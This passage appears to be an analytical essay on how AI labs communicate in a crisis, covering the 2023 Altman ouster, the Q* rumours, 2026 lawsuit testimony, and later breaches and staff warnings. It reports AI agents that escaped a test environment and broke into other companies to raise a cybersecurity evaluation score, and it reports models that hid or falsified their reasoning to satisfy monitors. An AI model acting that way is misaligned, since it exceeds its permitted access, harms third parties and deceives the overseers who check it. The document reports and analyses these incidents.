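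On Sunday the directors issued a second statement, which criticised Altman's "lack of transparency" but still gave no examples. They also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. Hundreds of employees were showing their support for Altman by posting hearts and the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people", though most of them knew no more about the board's reasons than anyone else.

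On Monday the staff sent the board a letter threatening to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft's chief executive had offered to hire all of them, so the directors had to take the threat seriously. Fortune (2023) reported early on that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier, signed too and said he had never intended to harm the company.

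Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. He had been out of his job for four days, and the directors still hadn't explained publicly what he had done.

### The letter about Q*

On 22 November, Reuters offered an explanation. Its article, which TechCentral reprinted, cited two people familiar with the matter, who said several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before Altman's dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was connected with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Given enough computing power, the project's model could solve mathematical problems at the level of school pupils. This made some researchers optimistic because a model that works out the one right answer to a problem may be reasoning rather than just imitating text.

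Reuters said that it hadn't seen the letter or heard back from the people who wrote it, and that it couldn't verify what Q* could do. Its sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. But many readers remembered only that OpenAI had sacked its chief executive after finding something dangerous. Altman's remark at the summit made that story more believable, because he seemed to have hinted at the same discovery the day before he lost his job.

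But The Verge (2023) soon quoted a person familiar with the matter who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking who also denied that the letter had arrived and doubted that anyone had written it.

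Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* compared the number of sources on each side. At that point, Reuters had two and The Verge had one. The count doesn't settle much, because The Verge's source may have been one of the two who later spoke to The Messenger, and anyone close to the board had a reason to deny that the board had ignored or acted on a frightening letter. The accounts are also partly compatible, since researchers could have written a letter that never reached the directors.

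A message from Murati to the staff added to the confusion. According to The Verge, Reuters' article said she had told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that she had only told them what the media were reporting, without commenting on whether it was accurate. The version TechCentral reprinted doesn't contain the phrase, but says one source described the message as acknowledging the project and a letter, and includes the company's reply. If Murati was only warning her colleagues about an article, she could have avoided the misunderstanding by adding a sentence saying that the claim was false or that she was neither confirming nor denying it.

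### What testimony showed later

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued the company over its turn towards profit. Most of what is known about Altman's dismissal came out in that lawsuit. In May 2026 Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said he had collected evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors. His memo was 52 pages long.

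Murati described similar behaviour in recorded testimony, saying that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner said the directors had their own worries about Altman's resistance to oversight, and that the evidence from Murati and Sutskever reinforced them. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the alleged lies and omissions concerned OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's stake in its start-up fund and the release of products including ChatGPT.

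Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The evidence against him has weaknesses. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked her claims with several of the people she described. He called the board's process rushed and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

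In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the old board. The firm found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That supports Lightcap's memo, which ruled out any cause related to safety or finance. But directors can lose trust in a chief executive because of what he tells them about safety, even if they don't think any product is unsafe, so Lightcap probably left his colleagues with too simple a picture.

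| Question | What the public could read in November 2023 | What has come out since |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the directors dismiss Altman? | He was not "consistently candid"; no examples | Allegations that he misled directors and executives on several subjects, which he disputes |
| When did the trouble start? | Nothing definite; Reuters mentioned a longer list of grievances | Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year |
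| What was Murati's part? | Interim chief executive, then a supporter of Altman's return | She had supplied much of the evidence against him |
| Did researchers write to the board about Q*? | Two anonymous sources said yes; others said the letter never arrived | As far as is publicly known, nobody has produced a copy |
| Did Q* exist? | Several reports that it did, with little detail | Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry |

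The dates are the best evidence against Q* as the main cause of Altman's dismissal. Sutskever already wanted Altman removed in 2022, which a discovery made in the autumn of 2023 can't explain. Field's long account of the trial evidence doesn't mention Q*. The letter may have existed and may have worried one or more directors, but it isn't needed to explain the dismissal.

The people who found Q* exciting were partly right. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering and that press reports linked to Strawberry. Journalists had therefore learned of a real capability almost ten months before the public could use it, but they connected it to the wrong event.

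### What 747 signatures meant

The staff letter was one of the most effective in the technology industry's history. It shows that nearly everyone at OpenAI wanted Altman back, or at least preferred his return to the company's collapse. It is poor evidence of whether the board was right, because the board hadn't told the signatories what he was supposed to have done. Many of them also owned a stake in the company, which would have been worth little if everyone had left.

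Some of the people behind the letter knew much more. Murati, the first to sign, had texted Altman in the early hours of Monday that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. Altman asked her whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Later that morning she described the letter to an executive at Microsoft as "our petition". The staff's protest was probably sincere, but Altman was involved in discussing when to deliver it.

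Toner testified that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had helped cause Altman's dismissal. We can't know how many people would have signed the letter if she had told them. They might have wanted him back anyway, and she may have feared for her position. But the directors had counted on her to make their decision credible, and they withheld evidence that would have helped her do it.

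The directors misjudged their staff as well. Sutskever said in his deposition that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also recalled a meeting in which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and Toner answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Her answer is a defensible reading of a charitable purpose, since a charity meant to benefit humanity doesn't have to survive in all circumstances, but it was a terrible thing for frightened employees to hear about. According to Sutskever, the directors also briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, so the staff were making their choice without knowing all the possible outcomes.

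The directors may have had good reasons to say little. Describing specific incidents could have exposed Murati and others as sources and invited a lawsuit from Altman. Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent his memo as a disappearing email. The directors could still have told staff, without naming anyone, that senior colleagues had brought them written evidence over several weeks and that the decision had nothing to do with a new model. Staff might not have believed them, but journalists would have had a plain denial on record five days before the story about Q*.

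### The breaches of summer 2026

In 2023 people suspected that an unreleased model had caused events that it probably hadn't. When an unreleased model was involved in events in July 2026, the public didn't know at first.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that intruders had broken into its systems. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own AI agents on 20 July, according to its August technical report, and told the public the next day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says the agents had escaped a closed test environment and also entered a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score in a cybersecurity evaluation.

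OpenAI took about a day to announce what it had found, which is quick, but finding it took longer. For four days, outsiders discussed a break-in whose cause was recorded in another company's test logs. Staff at a lab can shorten such a delay if somebody asks them to look. When a company that a lab's agents could have reached reports a breach, the head of security should ask everyone who ran agents at the time to search their records, and say that nobody will be punished for finding something.

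Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Staff and outsiders could tell from this that the chief executive took the breach seriously, but they needed the technical report to find out what had happened.

OpenAI was much slower in another case. In August it learned of a June intrusion involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. The company may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened and whom to tell. But a government can begin its own search with just a date and the name of an affected system, before the investigation is finished.

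Employees who knew about the Medicare intrusion in August were in a difficult position, because SB 53 doesn't protect someone who writes to a foreign government, even when that government's own systems are affected. The lab should therefore tell staff who is responsible for notifying each affected organisation, and confirm when that person has done so. Otherwise, conscientious employees have to guess whether anyone has told the organisation.

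### Two dozen anonymous sources

On 24 November 2026, Axios published Mills's report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the newest models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

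Some sources thought the problem was technical and fixable, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and a third group favoured keeping the best models inside the labs and selling only products built on them. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that staff were worried or said how many were.

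Politicians reacted within a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the responses of four senators. Mark Kelly asked for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies". Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately. Chris Van Hollen said inaction was not an option. Brian Schatz called the alarm "nearly universal" and said it was indefensible to leave the matter until next year.

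Schatz's description went beyond the evidence. Suppose the two companies have 10,000 employees between them (an invented number). A good reporter could find two dozen who think the newest models are unsafe to release, whether 5% of employees (500 people) or 60% hold that view. The number of sources makes it very unlikely that one or two disgruntled people misled Mills, but it doesn't show whether the worry is a minority view.

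The sources may not be independent. If ten of them heard about the same test at the same meeting, their accounts are good evidence of what somebody said there but much weaker evidence of what the model did. The report names no model and gives no test scores or failure rates. It rarely separates the two companies, so readers usually can't tell whether a failure happened at Anthropic, OpenAI or both. Its most memorable quotation, from a researcher who said models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", is a prediction about systems smarter than people, and Mills writes that the internal models haven't reached that point.

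These points don't show that the report is wrong. The July breaches had already shown that unreleased models could escape a test, and both companies had published admissions of safety problems. Many of the sources could speak only anonymously because their contracts forbid them to discuss their work.

Greg Casar, the congressman who had questioned Anthropic in August, said the public deserved to hear "directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testimony at a hearing would fill several of the gaps, because lawmakers could ask witnesses which model they mean, whether they saw the test themselves, and how many colleagues disagree. In a closed session, witnesses could answer without helping attackers or rivals.

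Companies could show how many of their technical staff oppose a model's release by commissioning an anonymous survey and publishing the result. Lawmakers would learn more from a finding such as "Of the 900 people who work with this model, 31% think we should not release it" than from another dozen anonymous interviews. An outside body would have to run the survey, because staff who fear retaliation won't trust their employer to keep it anonymous.

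IBTimes UK also noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning the report appeared. The timing doesn't show that the report caused the fall. But because the two coincided, employees and investors will read every later statement from the company for its effect on the share price, whatever the company meant by it.

The next day Axios published a different story, about a view inside Anthropic that people will inevitably give up some autonomy to very intelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied himself on social media that he didn't believe people should surrender their free will to AI systems and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". Readers could quote this back to him if he ever argued otherwise. Axios had only a spokesperson's reply on the more urgent question of whether the company's newest models could be controlled.

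### Signing a name

More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also spoken openly by signing a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It urges the US government to back an international system that could slow AI development. The signatories say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

Only thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, six of them anonymously. By 2026 signing was much safer, partly because the companies no longer objected. According to Axios, Altman said that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

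The company's help makes the petition harder to interpret. Some people may have signed because they were afraid of what they had seen, and others because their employer approved and their colleagues were signing. A lab might also welcome a rule that slowed its rivals. But lawmakers can now find 1,200 people to question, and an employee who has signed in public has less to lose by explaining why.

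OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compared a rapid acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said the labs must coordinate to slow the race. Alex Zhao, also a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. Both made arguments about policy and disclosed nothing about any particular model.

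The petition shows who holds an opinion and roughly how many share it, but it contains no facts about unreleased models. The anonymous sources in the Axios report described the models' behaviour but couldn't show how widely colleagues shared their fears. A journalist or congressional committee can use the two together by asking named signatories about the anonymous claims.

### Whether disclosing first keeps trust

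Companies often hesitate to announce bad news because they expect it to damage them. But if the news will come out anyway, the useful comparison is between announcing it themselves and letting somebody else do it. Psychologists call announcing it yourself "stealing thunder".

The idea that bad news does less harm when you disclose it yourself was tested on mock juries before anyone applied it to companies. In 1993 Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle ran simulated trials in which some jurors heard damaging information about one side first from the opposing lawyer, others heard it first from the side it damaged, and a third group didn't hear it at all. The information did less harm when the side it damaged raised it first.

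In a 2005 study by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, participants read about a company crisis that either the company or another party had revealed first. Those who learned of it from the company rated the company as more credible, and people who found the company more credible tended to think the crisis less severe. In three experiments published in 2014, Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe found that consumers trusted a company more, and were more willing to choose its products, if it had disclosed the bad news itself.

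In a 2003 study, Arpan and Pompper tested how journalists respond when an organisation discloses a crisis first. The journalists found a spokesperson who volunteered the news more credible, but they also became more interested in the story and didn't write about it more favourably. A lab that announces its own accident should therefore expect more coverage at first.

The advantage also depends on people believing the company is being frank. In another mock trial, Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found that the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side was using a tactic. AI companies are open to the same accusation, because critics already describe their warnings as advertisements.

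These experiments measured small shifts in verdicts or ratings, usually minutes after people had read about a stranger's case. We can't infer from them how much trust a real lab would keep after a year of incidents. Most importantly, the participants were outsiders, whereas employees will compare the company's account with what they saw at work. An incomplete confession that satisfies the public may persuade staff that the company is still hiding something.

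Disclosing an event is probably also different from disclosing its cause. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July breach, but OpenAI was apparently the first to reveal that its own agents had carried it out. The evidence above suggests that OpenAI kept more credibility than it would have if a journalist or Hugging Face's investigators had identified the agents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI lost any such advantage to the extent that officials noticed how long it had already known.

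### What to tell staff, and who should tell them

Suppose the lab in the banking example confirmed the two flaws on day 7 and told the vendor that afternoon. On day 20, a newspaper reports that one of the lab's models has "broken into a bank". The chief scientist happens to resign the same morning. By lunchtime, half the company thinks she left in protest, and a few people have said so online.

The head of security could send everyone this message within an hour or two:

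> In a test this month, one of our unreleased models broke into a copy of software that banks use. The copy was on machines cut off from the internet. We have found no sign that the model has entered a real bank's systems, and we are still checking. The software's maker has known about the flaws since day 7 and is working on repairs. We won't name the product until it is repaired, because naming it sooner would help criminals. Our chief scientist told us last month that she was leaving, and she has asked us to say that her decision is unrelated. Please don't discuss the flaws outside the company, though you remain free to report a concern to a regulator. We will write again at five o'clock, even if we have nothing new.

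The message corrects the newspaper's mistake and admits the part that is true. It says "we have found no sign" and "we are still checking" because a flat denial could turn out to be false by evening. Lightcap's 2023 memo ruled out five broad subjects within a day of the dismissal, and staff could not judge how he knew. It is safer to rule out one specific thing and give the reason.

The company should mention the resignation because staff will otherwise connect it to the model themselves. If the chief scientist had resigned over the model, the company couldn't honestly deny it. It could say that she disagreed with a decision about the model and invite her to explain her view to colleagues. If she wanted to keep her reasons private, the company should say only that.

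Promising staff a time for the next message also helps, because people are less likely to guess if they know when they will hear more. Lightcap's memo reached reporters within hours, so the company should assume that this message will too. It shouldn't contradict the company's public statement or include details that criminals could use.

The message should come from someone who has seen the evidence and isn't defending their own conduct. Here that is the head of security, who can read the test logs and answer questions about them. A chief executive may need to speak as well, especially if people could lose their jobs, but staff learn little from a general assurance by someone who wasn't there. Team managers should receive the same text a few minutes before other staff, so they don't invent their own answers.

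If the crisis concerns the chief executive, the explanation has to come from the directors. They should choose one director to meet staff on the first day, take questions, and explain what kind of conduct was at issue, how the directors checked the evidence and what they can't discuss. Before announcing anything, the directors should also ask the successor whether he or she accepts the decision and will defend it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors appointed Murati without being sure of this, and by the following Monday she had signed the letter demanding that they resign.

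Lawyers often advise the company to say less, because any sentence may be quoted in a lawsuit. That risk is a good reason to leave out guesses about blame and to have a lawyer read the message, but a weak reason to send nothing, because employees will talk to each other and to journalists regardless. If the company has told them nothing, it is partly responsible for any facts they get wrong.
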